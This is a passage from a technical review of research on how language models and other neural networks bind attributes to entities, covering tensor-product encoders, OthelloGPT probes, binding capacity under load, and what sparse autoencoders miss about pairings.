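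Zhang and McCoy's causal test used prompts such as "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which the model should continue with "actor". Ordinary activation patching, a form of interchange intervention, would copy in an activation from a prompt about a linguist. Zhang and McCoy instead used an encoder to calculate the difference between the two activations, as W · vec((f_linguist − f_actor) r_subjectᵀ). They did this at every layer and token position in three language models, and the effects correlated at 0.9998 or higher with those of ordinary patching.

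The encoder thus predicts which change in the activations will alter the answer. But the change had the most effect at the subject word in early layers and at the last token in late layers. The subject word has its own position, and the last token has to carry only one answer, so neither has to hold several pairs. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the predicted changes affect behaviour than that the model packs all of a sentence's pairs into one vector.

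### Whole lists and sentences in transformers

McCoy and colleagues (2026) designed a network to avoid this problem. In their "bottleneck transformer", an encoder reads a list of up to six letters, but the decoder receives only the vector at the first position, so that vector has to contain the whole list. They trained ten of these networks on each of three tasks: copying the list, reversing it, and alternating between its two ends.

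Average substitution accuracy with roles counted from both ends was 0.973 for reversing and above 0.99 for the other two tasks. Unordered sums did poorly, as did roles based on neighbouring letters. The latter scheme has 729 possible roles instead of 21, so extra parameters alone do not produce a good fit. A transformer can therefore learn to store six bindings in one vector as an additive code when it has no alternative.

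Comparing roles shows which pairs make up the sum, except when one set of roles includes all the information in another. For example, an encoder with roles counted from both ends would also fit a network that counts only from the left, so its success does not mean that the network records both distances. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge this and aim only to show that some tensor product fits.

They then studied the vectors that seven language models produce at the full stop after a list or sentence. For each model, they trained a separate six-layer transformer to reconstruct the text from that vector. These decoders exactly reconstructed all of the simple subject-verb-object sentences, usually more than 85 per cent of the lists of three to five nouns, and usually more than half of the more complex sentences. On simple sentences and lists, they did about as well with vectors from the tensor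 product encoder as with the real ones.

On complex sentences, reconstructions from the encoder's vectors were more accurate than those from the real vectors, often by a large margin. McCoy and colleagues take this to mean that the language models have a noisy tensor-product code and that the encoder removes the noise. Some of this apparent noise may be information that the model uses but the reconstruction doesn't need. Roles based on word order fitted these sentences substantially better than roles based on grammar, so the vector at the full stop seems to encode the sentence more as a sequence of words than as a parse.

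Reconstruction by a separate network doesn't show that the language model uses the vector. McCoy and colleagues therefore replaced the activations of GPT-OSS-20B at every layer for all input tokens that varied within a task, and let the model generate its own answer. The tasks covered arithmetic, syllogisms, short Python programs and grammatical changes to sentences. They report that the model's behaviour stayed largely the same.

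This tests the encoder much more strictly than fitting the vector at one full stop. However, it doesn't show whether binding relies on vectors that hold several pairs. Every word still has its own position, so the model could answer from constructed vectors that each describe one word and its place.

Their interventions address binding more directly. For an input such as "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they changed the role of "clever" from the subject's adjective to the object's, and the network behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. Because only the word's role changed, the result ties the fitted roles to the network's behaviour. An additive code with an unrelated vector for each word-role pair would permit the same edit, since one could subtract the old pair's vector and add the new one's.

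### Pairs left out of the fitting

An encoder that has learned "2" in every position except the first can predict the vector for "2" in first position only if that vector follows a pattern that the other digit-position pairs reveal.

For each of the six positions, Zhang and McCoy left one combination of token and position out of the encoder's training data. They then tested the encoder on sequences that contained at least one of these combinations. The networks had seen all the combinations in their own training, so the test measures how regular their representations are, not whether they can handle new combinations.

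| Network | Task | Accuracy, seen pairs | Accuracy, unseen pairs | R², unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Copy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| LSTM | Copy | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| GRU | Copy | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Plain | Reverse | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| LSTM | Reverse | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| GRU | Reverse | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

The encoder had enough dimensions to assign any vector to an unseen pair, and the formula did not guarantee a good one. Its success therefore reflects regularity in the networks and training's tendency to find simple solutions. The decoder also had to place the unseen token correctly, which would be impossible from an unordered sum. These results are the study's best evidence that a token has related vectors in different positions, though they are weaker for the GRUs, where up to 18 per cent of outputs were wrong.

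For sentences, Zhang and McCoy withheld seven nouns from the subject role and seven others from the object role during training. Average R² across the three embedding models was 0.97 on sentences whose word-role pairs had all appeared in training and 0.95 on sentences with unseen pairs. The second figure is weaker evidence of generalization than it appears, because 4,900 of the 5,145 test sentences with an unseen pair had only one, and the encoder had been trained on the other two pairs.

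Recognising the noun without its role also raises R². If "professor" adds much the same vector to a sentence wherever it appears, an encoder trained on sentences with "professor" only as an object will reproduce most of the vector for "professor" as a subject. Applying a subject probe to the constructed vectors for these sentences would show whether the role had carried over. Zhang and McCoy report only R² for this test, and they ran it on the embedding models but not the language models.

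McCoy and colleagues (2026) report the same kind of generalisation more widely. For example, an encoder trained without "scientist" as a subject still works on sentences where it is the subject. They also argue that a language model is unlikely to have a separate, unrelated vector for every combination of word and position, because there would be too many. The argument is plausible for a large vocabulary, but it doesn't show which shared code the model uses. Attention heads that copy words into fixed slots would also produce related vectors for one word in different roles, without learning each combination separately.

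### Reading a game board from one vector

A tensor product probe reverses the direction of the fit. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) applied one to OthelloGPT, an eight-layer transformer trained on transcripts of 20 million Othello games. The model receives only a list of moves, such as D3 and E3, and predicts which moves are legal next. Earlier research had found that linear probes could recover the whole board from the model's activations if they labelled each square as empty, occupied by the player about to move, or occupied by the opponent.

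This is a clear case of many bindings at one token position. The vector after the latest move has 512 numbers, and the probes can read the state of all 64 squares from it. Ordinary linear probes use a separate direction for each combination of square and state, which makes 192. Lee and colleagues instead turned the activation h into a matrix B and scored each combination with two learned vectors:

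```
B = M(h)
score(square s, state c) = r_sᵀ B f_c
```

M is a linear map, r_s is a vector for the square, and f_c is a vector for its state. Both vectors are fixed after training, so the score is still linear in h. The probe is therefore a linear probe whose 192 directions must be built from shared parts.

With 64 dimensions for the squares and 2 for the states, this is no restriction. Let r_s select row s of B, which contains two numbers, x and y. With f_empty = (0, 0), f_player = (1, 0) and f_opponent = (0, 1), the scores for that square are 0, x and y. M can make x and y any linear functions of the activation. Two numbers are enough for three states because a classifier compares scores, so adding the same amount to all three does not affect the result. A probe of this size can therefore reproduce any set of linear probes for the board, even if the probes for different squares have nothing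 in common. Lee and colleagues also make this point, and say that their full-size probe only rewrites the linear ones.

They therefore concentrate on a smaller probe with 52 dimensions for the 64 squares. It still reaches 99 per cent accuracy, the same as the linear probes, but uses 56,582 parameters where they use 98,304. If the linear probes also used only two directions for each square, they would need 128 × 512 = 65,536 parameters, and the reduction would be about 14 per cent instead of 42.

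To check whether the linear probes were simply redundant, Lee and colleagues also used singular value decomposition to compress the 192 directions into fewer shared ones. With 80 shared directions, which gave about as many parameters as their own probe, accuracy was only 85 per cent, and it took 120 to reach 99 per cent. This comparison favours their probe because it was trained for accuracy at its reduced size, while the decomposition only compressed existing probes. A fairer comparison would be a linear probe trained from the start with a limit of 104 directions, the number of entries in B.

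A control in the same study casts more doubt on the argument from compression. Lee and colleagues gave every combination of square and state a random vector, added up the 64 vectors for each real board position, and trained a tensor product probe on the sums. The random vectors have no shared structure, but the probe again reached 99 per cent accuracy. If this probe had the same 52 dimensions, as the analysis implies, then high accuracy at that size is not evidence of shared structure in OthelloGPT. Each square has only three states, so a probe can probably tolerate the interference from fitting 64 squares into 52 dimensions.

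The same control makes the geometric evidence more convincing. Lee and colleagues compared the squares' vectors and found that about 60 per cent of a square's nearest neighbours in vector space were also its neighbours on the board. They then measured how much of the similarity between two squares' vectors could be explained by the squares' distance in rows and columns.

| Data used to train the probe | R² |
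|---|---|
| OthelloGPT's activations | 0.54 |
| Random vectors for each pair, real board positions | 0.24 |
| Boards with random states | 0.03 |

Some of the board's layout thus comes from the positions that occur in real games, where neighbouring squares tend to have related states. The rest seems to come from OthelloGPT. The exact angles need some caution because the solution is not unique. One can stretch the vectors for the squares and compensate in M, which changes the similarities between squares but leaves every score the same. All three probes had the same form and training objective, so the difference between them is more reliable than the value of 0.54 alone.

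The interventions support the board state as a whole more than its division into squares and states. Lee and colleagues changed the state of one or more squares in the model's activations and compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. To change a square's state, they added

```
r_s (f_new − f_old)ᵀ
```

to B and mapped the difference back into the activation. There were almost no errors, even when they combined several changes. However, adding directions from the ordinary linear probes worked about as well, and they searched over the strength of the intervention separately for each test case. The model does use these bindings to choose its moves, but the success of the edits gives no reason to prefer a tensor product to 192 separate directions.

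Multiplying out the probe's parts gives one effective direction for each square and state, and these directions closely match the independently trained linear probes. At full size the match is unavoidable. At 56 dimensions it remains close, as expected from a mild compression of the same directions. Lee and colleagues do not claim that OthelloGPT computes tensor products or has separate subspaces for squares and states. The model has 512 dimensions and needs 128 directions, so it has room to give each square-state pair its own direction. The evidence that it uses a more compact encoding is mainly geometric.

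### Sequences that a linear probe cannot read

Both methods assume that a network adds its pairs together, but a probe of this kind must also be able to separate them linearly. Csordás, Potts, Manning and Geiger argued in 2024 that recurrent networks can store sequences in non-linear representations, which challenges the view that each item has its own direction.

Zhang and McCoy found signs of this in their own networks. When a GRU had to reverse six tokens, linear probes identified the last input token every time but the first only 59 per cent of the time. For an LSTM, accuracy on the first token was 66 per cent. Both networks still reversed every sequence correctly, and their decoders did so in more than 99.9 per cent of cases when given the encoder's vectors instead. Zhang and McCoy conclude that tensor products can describe codes like those Csordás and colleagues found.

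A tensor-product representation can hold information that a linear probe cannot read, as decimal notation shows. The digits 2, 1 and 7 can be stored as the single number 2.17, which is 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.1 + 7 × 0.01. This is a tensor product in which the digits are the fillers and the place values are the roles. A linear probe on a single number can assign each answer to only one unbroken range, so it cannot read the second digit, which is 1 at both 2.17 and 3.17 but takes other values in between. A decoder that works in steps can recover the second digit by reading the 2, subtracting it, multiplying the rest by ten and reading the 1.

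The roles in this code are one-dimensional, so they are far from independent and linear unbinding fails. The reversing GRU may do something similar, since the tokens it had to output first were the easiest to read, but Zhang and McCoy did not test for different scales. A good encoder fit would not refute a claim that the code is non-linear, because the fit describes how the pairs combine, whereas the probes and the decoder differ in how they separate them. Similarly, a tensor product probe that failed on a transformer's vector would not rule out a tensor product, because the later layers might recover the pairs in several steps.

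## How binding fails as the number of pairs grows

A language model that reliably recalls a single entity-attribute pair can still make mistakes when the text contains several. The number of pairs in a context is its load, K. A recall curve shows how often a model gives the right attribute at each load, and it falls as K grows.

In an unreviewed preprint, *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (September 2026), Ravulapalli and Chadha measured how quickly binding accuracy falls in small open models as the number of pairs grows. Each prompt lists K pairs of a noun and an action word, followed by D unrelated tokens and a query about one of the nouns, in the form "The task for ... is:". The model's answer is whichever of 25 action words it scores highest, so random guessing is right 4 per cent of the time.

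To compare models, they rescale recall so that 1 means the model does as well as it does with a single pair, and 0 means chance:

```
r(K) = (recall with K pairs − 0.04) / (recall with one pair − 0.04)
```

K50 is the load at which r falls to one half on a smooth curve fitted to the data. A coarser measure, k*, is the smallest tested load at which r is below one half. For a model that recalls a single pair 96 per cent of the time, r is one half when recall is 50 per cent.

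A low k* can result from guessing alone. A model that picked one of the listed action words at random would be right every time with one pair, half the time with two and a third of the time with three, so its recall would cross the midpoint at two or three pairs without any binding.

### Model size and the midpoint

Ravulapalli and Chadha measured recall curves with up to 64 pairs for twelve models of at most 3 billion parameters. Eleven of the curves reached the midpoint, and the number of pairs at which they did so, K50, grew roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.82 (R² = 0.73). On the fitted line, K50 rises from about 4 pairs at 300 million parameters to about 27 at 3 billion, an increase of about 6.6 times for ten times the parameters.

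The exponent is uncertain because the eleven models come from only four families. Its 95 per cent interval runs from 0.67 to 1.25, so ten times the parameters could mean 5 to 18 times the load. Individual models can also be far from the line. OPT-1.3B has a K50 of 38, almost three times the fitted value for its size. The fit leaves out OLMo-2-1B, which was still above the midpoint at 64 pairs, but the area under the recall curve also increases with size across all twelve models.

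K50 is a poor guide to how many pairs a model can recall reliably. The fitted curve has the form

```
r(K) = 1 / (1 + (K / K50)^β)
```

where β sets how steeply it falls. Keeping r at 0.9 requires K to be at most K50 · (1/9)^(1/β). With a K50 of 20, that allows about 6 pairs if β is 1.8, the steepest slope they found, but only 2 if β is 1. Models with a higher K50 tended to have shallower curves, so extra size may help less when a task demands reliable recall. Ravulapalli and Chadha derive the conditions under which the exponent would stay the same at a stricter standard, but they did not measure it there.

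Tasks that depend on several pairs at once are harder still. If a model recalls each of five pairs 90 per cent of the time, the chance that it recalls all five is between 50 and 90 per cent, depending on how often its errors coincide. If the errors are independent, the chance is 59 per cent.

### Larger models and training recipes

A coarser sweep covered 30 open models with up to 12 billion parameters. One could not recall a single pair. In the others, k* ranged from 3 to 24, the highest value the task could measure.

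| Series | Parameters (billions) | k* |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.41, 1.4, 2.8, 6.9, 12 | 3, 4, 6, 4, 4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7 | 3, 10, 24 or more, 16 |

The Pythia series hardly improves over a 29-fold increase in size. Qwen2.5 improves quickly at first, but its 7B model does worse than its 3B model. Ravulapalli and Chadha link the difference to the training recipe, by which they mean everything from data and tokenizer to architecture. The median k* was 3 for models with pre-2023 recipes and 16 for models with newer ones.

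It is doubtful whether the recipe is responsible. The older OPT-6.7B reached 24, while the newer OLMoE reached only 6. In the full recall curves of the smaller models, the recipe made no detectable difference after accounting for size, but only three of those eleven models were new. The sweep and the recall curves also give conflicting results for individual models. OPT-1.3B has a k* of 10 in the sweep but a K50 of 38. The GPT-2 models have a k* of 3 in the sweep but were left out of the curves because they recalled even a single pair too poorly.

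Adding pairs also makes the text longer, so this task does not fully separate the effect of more pairs from the effect of longer text. Padding tests by Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that, for short lists, the number of pairs matters more than the number of tokens.

### Distractors and training time

Unrelated text between the pairs and the query reduces recall even when there is only one pair. Across the twelve models, a block of 256 tokens lowered single-pair recall by a median of 0.14, with losses from 0.02 in Qwen2.5-1.5B to 0.54 in Pythia-410M.

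The block's measured effect on capacity depends on how the midpoint is set. K50 falls to a median of 54 per cent of its earlier value if the midpoint is based on single-pair recall without the block, but only to 96 per cent if it is based on single-pair recall with the block in place. In many of these models, distractors therefore seem to lower recall by a similar proportion at every number of pairs, rather than make each additional pair harder to recall.

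Another set of runs does not fit this pattern well. With eight pairs, the same length of distractor text reduced median recall across eight models from 0.54 to 0.20. If recall had fallen by the same proportion as it typically did with a single pair, it would have been about 0.47. This comparison is rough because the two sets of runs used different models.

Learning the task from scratch also takes much longer with more pairs. In two implementations with transformers of 1.3 to 5 million parameters, the median number of training steps among successful runs was about 766 · K^2.58 in one and 667 · K^2.12 in the other, where K is the number of pairs. Doubling the number of pairs therefore multiplied the steps by about 6 and 4, respectively. The second exponent is especially uncertain, because it falls to 1.7 without the two runs at eight pairs.

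One of these small transformers, with about 5 million parameters, could learn to handle 3.7 pairs, while the size law for pretrained models predicts only 0.14. Ravulapalli and Chadha warn against treating this difference as a 26-fold gain from training. The 3.7 measures what training runs can learn, while the 0.14 is a K50, the number of pairs at which a recall curve crosses its midpoint, and a K50 below one pair has no meaning.

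### What a recall curve leaves open

A recall curve does not show where a failure occurs. Suppose a model has a usable record of the queried pair with probability s, retrieves it with probability a if the record exists, and otherwise guesses with a chance b of being right. Its recall is then

```
recall = b + (1 − b) · s · a
```

Recall is the same whether half the records are missing (s = 0.5, a = 1) or every record is there but the model fails to retrieve half of them (s = 1, a = 0.5).

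A record could be unusable because the tags of different pairs are too close together to tell apart. The tags could also be distinct while attention spreads over several pairs. Or it could be that attention selects the right pair, but later computation doesn't use the information it retrieves.

Binding may fail because the tags become crowded, since the model that Feng and Steinhardt tested could only guess when they moved two tags close together. Ravulapalli and Chadha looked for crowding in the vectors at the entity words. Across 29 models, k* tended to be higher when these vectors spread over more directions (correlation 0.64) and lower when they overlapped more.

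But the overlap did not help predict which answers would be wrong. In seven models, the pair's place in the list predicted errors with an AUROC between 0.59 and 0.84, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding the overlap raised the AUROC by less than 0.005. The models also did not tend to give the action word of the entity whose vector overlapped most with the correct entity's.

These results don't rule out the tags as a cause of the errors. If a tag mainly records order of mention, as much of the evidence suggests, then controlling for a pair's place in the list also controls for its tag and removes the effect being tested. An entity word comes before its action word, so its vector cannot contain the pairing. In four models, probes on these vectors identified the entity perfectly but the action word only at about chance. The geometric measures describe how distinctly a model represents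 the entities and do not establish a mechanism for the errors. Ravulapalli and Chadha also no longer have the script that produced the figures for the 29 models, so they cannot check which tokens it measured.

### When attention finds the right item

The case for diffuse attention comes partly from the N-back task, in which a model reads a series of letters and judges whether each one matches the letter N positions earlier. The model must bind letters to positions rather than attributes to entities, but its performance also declines as N increases. *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models* (2024) proposed that this happens because attention spreads over more items.

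Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, tested this in 15 pretrained models with up to 14 billion parameters. For each model, Gong found the five attention heads that mattered most for the task and checked where they attended when the model missed a true match. These heads nearly always gave the right letter at least as much attention as either of its neighbours. The exceptions were 16 per cent of misses at N = 2 and 7 to 8 per cent at N = 3 and 4.

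Gong then intervened on the models and measured d′, which is 0 when a model cannot distinguish matches from non-matches and increases as it distinguishes them better. Without intervention, the median d′ fell from 2.57 at N = 1 to 0.91 at N = 4.

| Intervention | Median change in d′ |
|---|---|
| Sharpen attention in the three most important heads | +0.05 |
| Remove half the letter information from every earlier item except the right one | +0.60 |
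| Remove random directions from those items instead | −0.03 |

The gain from blurring the other letters does not by itself rule out diffuse attention. Blurring would also help if attention leaked to neighbouring items, and it in effect marks the relevant item for the model. Stronger evidence is that attention was usually on the right letter already and sharpening it barely helped. Sharpening all the heads at once was rarely better, and in most cases the models did best with slightly flatter attention.

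So the error often arises after attention has found the item. In about half of the misses, the output of the important heads already pointed to the wrong answer. In most of the others, it pointed to the right answer and later layers lost it. Attention to the right position may not be enough, partly because a token's vector can also contain information about other items, as the slots for neighbouring characters do. *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) similarly concludes that models store several items in overlapping representations and have to suppress the irrelevant ones.

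Xiong and colleagues found that a two-layer transformer trained on such tasks could solve them perfectly, so the architecture does not make this failure inevitable. Larger models have this trouble too. *Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs* reports that 15 frontier models could repeat a list of digits almost perfectly but did very badly at reversing it. The paper attributes this to difficulty working with the digits rather than storing them, because the whole list remains in the context in both tasks.

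### Reading and repairing the right pair

*Legible Failures*, by Ravulapalli, Chadha and Abhinav Hari, tested whether a model's activations contain the right answer when the model makes a binding error. The prompts had eight pairs and 64 distractor tokens, and a linear probe read the activation at the end of the query. When a model answered wrongly, the probe identified the right action word 32 per cent of the time, averaged over 14 models, compared with 12.5 per cent for a random choice among the eight listed words. The probe's accuracy on these trials ranged from 8 per cent in Pythia-410M to 65 per cent in OPT-1.3B.

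If the probe guessed among the listed words whenever it could not read the answer, these figures imply that it could read the answer in a little over a fifth of the errors. This could be an underestimate, because the probe had only 400 examples to learn 25 words from. But the figures are not evidence that unused information explains most binding errors in these models.

Comparing the probe's reading with the model's answer gives a way to detect errors and possibly correct them. Where the two differed, the researchers subtracted the average activation for the model's word from the average for the probe's word, scaled the difference and added it to the activation at the query. The method did not use the correct answers. On prompts with six pairs and 256 distractor tokens, it raised accuracy in all eight models tested, by 17 percentage points on average. Accuracy rose from 32 to 75 per cent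 in Pythia-1.4B, but only from 25 to 29 per cent in DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. Random directions of the same length corrected far fewer errors.

The repair also turned between 3 and 36 per cent of the originally correct answers into wrong ones, depending on the model, because the probe sometimes misread a pair that the model had recalled correctly.

These gains show that the activations contained a better answer, but not that the model would normally have used it. When the researchers supplied the correct word instead of the probe's reading, the same intervention corrected at least 88 per cent of the errors in six of the eight models, so it can impose an answer that the model may never have represented. In a gentler test, they left the activations alone and repeated the pair read by the probe in the prompt, just before the query. This improved accuracy in five of six models, by 20 points on average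 across all six.

When a later instruction gave an entity a new action word, however, the probe did little better than guessing on the trials that the model got wrong. This would be expected if models put off working out the current state, as they seem to do when a text swaps objects between boxes.

### Interference from earlier values

A context can also contain many pairs because one entity has had many attributes. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models a shuffled stream of updates to 46 categories and asked for the latest value of each. For example, the value of "visual art" might be Pollock and later change to Basquiat. As the number of updates per category rose from 3 to 400, accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of that number. The wrong answers were mostly earlier values of the same category, but models invented more values when the number of updates was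 high.

The category's name matches all of its updates, so a lexical pointer cannot pick out the latest one. The model needs some record of order, and that signal becomes less precise in the middle of a long list.

Wang and Sun argue that interference, rather than the length of the text, causes the decline. In one control, they kept the text the same length and changed only how many categories they asked about. Llama 4 Maverick was almost perfect with two categories but got less than 5 per cent right with all 46. Neither the length of the text nor the number of earlier values in it can explain that difference, since both stayed the same. The control instead shows that accuracy falls when the model has to track and report many answers at once.

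Telling the models to forget earlier updates improved accuracy by less than 10 percentage points, and the errors then clustered around the instruction. Inserting a made-up exchange in which an assistant had already reported values for the earlier updates worked much better. With this exchange inserted, Gemini 2.0 Flash was as accurate with 150 updates per category as it normally was with 30 to 45.

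Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, used a similar task to test how well 39 models, including GPT-5, o3 and Claude 4.5 Opus, recalled the first and latest values in a category. As the number of values per category rose from 3 to 300, average accuracy on the latest value fell from 94 to 3 per cent. Accuracy on the first value was still 96 per cent with 50 values and fell to 25 per cent with 300. Both tests used the same texts, so the total number of pairs cannot explain why the latest value was so much harder to recall.

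Larger models were better at recalling the first value, and parameter count explained 49 per cent of the variation between models. For the latest value, it explained a statistically insignificant 6 per cent. Wang and Sun had found that larger models were better at resisting interference from earlier values, although their regression explained only 26 per cent of the variation. Chattaraj and Raj suggest that the relationship was weaker in their sample because it included more models that use only some of their parameters for each token. The size law for lists of separate pairs may therefore not apply when pairs compete for the same entity.

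The models also vary widely around these averages. On a scale that combines all the loads, with a maximum of about 188, Claude 4.5 Opus scored 178 for first values and 170 for latest values, while o1 scored 186 and 22. Therefore, not every large model declines severely, even among those from 2025. The study does not cover the leading models of late 2026.

With 200 or more values per category, accuracy on the latest values in a single session tended to be either above 85 per cent or below 5 per cent. If the model retrieved the latest value for each of the 46 categories independently, with a similar chance of success, most sessions would fall in between. Something shared by the whole session, such as whether the model is selecting late or early values, therefore seems to determine the outcome. This means a failure at high load does not necessarily show that each binding has become too weak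 to recover.

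## What sparse features lose about which attribute goes with which entity

A probe finds only the properties that researchers label in advance. Sparse autoencoders are a popular way to examine a model without choosing those properties first. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained on another model's activations. It rewrites each activation as a short list of features from a large learned dictionary. Many features correspond to recognisable concepts, but the list, like a plain sum, may contain green, blue, square and circle without showing which colour goes with which shape.

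### From an activation to a list of features

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the standard equations. For an activation x, the autoencoder computes

```
f  =  σ(W_enc x + b_enc)
x̂  =  W_dec f + b_dec
```

The function σ sets negative values to zero, or keeps only the largest few, so most entries of f are zero. Each of the others is the strength of one active feature. The second line multiplies every strength by that feature's direction, a column of W_dec, and adds the results to get x̂, an approximation of x. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

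```
‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)
```

Here S(f) grows with the number or total strength of the active features, and λ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. One dictionary that Leask and colleagues trained on GPT-2 Small has 49,152 features, about 42 of which are active at a typical token.

Suppose a single vector x represents a green square and a blue circle, and the dictionary has one feature for each colour and shape. The active features are green, square, blue and circle, and the same four are active if the colours are swapped. If their strengths are also the same, so is the reconstruction x̂. Any difference between the two original activations is then in the error, x − x̂, which the list of features doesn't include. The strengths could in principle preserve the pairing, for example if green and square were both at 1 and blue and circle both at 0.6, but a reader would have to know that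 equal strengths mark a pair.

### Single properties or whole pairs

The alternative is a conjunctive feature, one direction that stands for a whole pair. A list with "green square" and "blue circle" shows which colour goes with which shape, but the dictionary then has the same drawbacks as a network with a separate unit for every pair. Twenty colours and twenty shapes need 400 features instead of 40, and only the word "red" in their labels connects "red square" with "red circle".

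Conjunctive features help only if the activation preserves the pairing. If the activation is a plain sum of colour and shape vectors, no dictionary can recover which colour goes with which shape.

The sparsity penalty favours a single feature for a pair of attributes, such as red and square, even if colour and shape are independent in the data. If the vectors for red and square have length 1 and are at right angles, a red square activates two separate features at strength 1 each, for a total of 2. A single feature in the direction of their sum can reproduce the same vector at a strength of √2, about 1.41, so its penalty is lower. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes, where a small dictionary might learn six features, one per attribute, and a large one nine, one per combination.

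They looked for such compositions in real dictionaries by training a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. This meta-autoencoder had 2,304 features and used about four of them to describe each of the 49,152 GPT-2 features. One feature, for Albert Einstein, split into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. The parts accounted for 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, leaving much of what distinguishes the features unexplained.

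The result shows that large dictionaries contain composed features, but Einstein is a fixed concept rather than a pairing that one text creates. It also depends on how the model composes. If "red square" is the sum of a red and a square vector, its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with "red circle", and a second autoencoder can find the shared part. If the model instead uses a tensor product and the shape vectors are at right angles, the similarity is zero:

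```
(red ⊗ square) · (red ⊗ circle) = (red · red)(square · circle) = 0
```

The two features then share a factor, not a part that one can subtract, so a method that looks for sums would miss it.

Finding "red" with a linear probe would not show whether the model has separate features for colour and shape or one feature for each combination. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) considers a code with one unit for each colour-shape pair, using examples from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. A linear probe can detect red in this code by adding up all the red units, although none of them stands for red alone. The code also lets a later unit use a linear function to respond to black circles and white triangles but not to white circles or black triangles, which would be impossible with separate colour and shape units. A network might therefore form conjunctive features for reasons unrelated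 to the autoencoder's penalty.

### One concept in two roles

In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) make the general argument that a catalogue of features is incomplete without an account of how the network combines them. They also work out how several possible ways of combining features would affect a feature dictionary.

In the simplest case, a network adds one item's vector to a transformed copy of another's:

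```
z = x + A y
```

In the sum z = x + Ay, the matrix A moves y to a different part of the space so that the two items do not mix. The entity slots that Bogdan and Lindsey found may work this way. If x and y are both sparse sums of the same m features, an autoencoder trained on z is likely to find 2m features, v₁ to v_m and Av₁ to Av_m. Wattenberg and Viégas call the copies echo features. "Red" and its echo represent the same concept in two roles, but they look like unrelated entries in the autoencoder's dictionary.

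Echo features are a compromise between the two options above. With two slots, 20 colours and 20 shapes need 80 features, and the list "red here, square here, blue there, circle there" preserves which colour goes with which shape. The number of features grows with the number of slots rather than the number of possible partners. But the autoencoder doesn't label features as "here" or "there", or show that the two features for red represent the same colour, so A is still needed for that.

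Wattenberg and Viégas suggest looking for a single linear transformation that pairs up many redundant features. A fair test would have to check whether the transformation predicts pairs that weren't used to fit it, because there is always a matrix that maps a given set of linearly independent vectors onto any other set of the same size.

They also warn that echoes could mislead attempts to control a model. Suppose each token's vector records how toxic that token is and, through A, how toxic the previous one was. A probe trained at the last word of a prompt might detect toxicity through the echo alone. Subtracting the echo would then remove the record of the previous word's toxicity, but the model's next word may depend mainly on the current word's toxicity, so the best direction for prediction would differ from the best one for control. This example was hypothetical, but probes were later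 found, similarly, to read the prior-entity slot even where it had almost no effect on the answer.

A tensor product multiplies the features instead of duplicating them. If x contains features with strengths aᵢ and y contains features with strengths bⱼ, the compressed product is

```
r(x, y) = Σᵢⱼ aᵢ bⱼ π(vᵢ vⱼᵀ)
```

where π is the linear map that squeezes the grid into a vector of ordinary length. The m original features have become m² possible ones. Besides the size of the dictionary, this creates a shortage of data. In 8,000 examples spread evenly over 20 colours and 20 shapes, each colour appears 400 times but each pair only 20 times. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest that "inspiring" and "architecture" might both be common enough for an autoencoder to find while "inspiring architecture" is not. They call such missing features dark matter.

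They see possible signs of this multiplication in an earlier dictionary from Anthropic, which had no general feature for English prepositions but had separate features for prepositions in scientific text and in discussions of poetry. This evidence is only suggestive, because the sparsity penalty could produce the same split in a network that simply adds its features.

More recent work disagrees about how well autoencoders recover the basic features. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reports that they fail to generalise to new combinations, and traces the failure mainly to the dictionary of learned directions. Keeping that dictionary but replacing the encoder with a slower method that searches for the best sparse description of each example did not close the generalisation gap. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) proves that under certain conditions even an autoencoder with too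 few features will recover some of the true ones. The proof assumes that activations are sparse sums of nearly independent directions. If those directions stand for single colours and shapes, even perfect recovery produces only a list of colours and shapes, without showing which colour goes with which shape.

### Whether a dictionary can contain binding vectors

Sparse autoencoders may also have trouble with tags of the kind that Feng and Steinhardt found. A tag has no meaning outside its text and only has to differ from the other tags there. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that the tags could therefore be close to random from one text to the next, and an autoencoder would then have no recurring direction to learn.

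Later evidence makes this less likely. Experiments by Dai and colleagues suggest that the tag largely records order of mention. If so, "second pair" recurs in many texts, and a dictionary might well include a feature for it. The dictionary could also split a continuous direction into several features, each covering part of its range. No one appears to have tested whether autoencoders trained on ordinary text contain features that act as binding vectors. An experiment could look for features that differ between the first and second pairs, swap their strengths, and check whether the model swaps its answers.

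Even a dictionary with such features would not represent the pairing at any single token. At "Thailand" in the text about Alice and Bob, the active features might be "Thailand" and "second pair", with none for Bob. A reader could link the country to Bob only by finding the other token where "second pair" is active.

### A dictionary built from a tensor product

Zhang and McCoy calculated an autoencoder from the tensor product encoder they had fitted to their subject-verb-object sentences, rather than training one and trying to interpret its features. The calculated autoencoder has one feature for each of the 159 word-role pairs, such as "subject is actor".

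The strength of the feature for word w in role j is

```
ReLU( d · (h − b) ),   where d = (W⁺)ᵀ (u_j ⊗ f_w)
```

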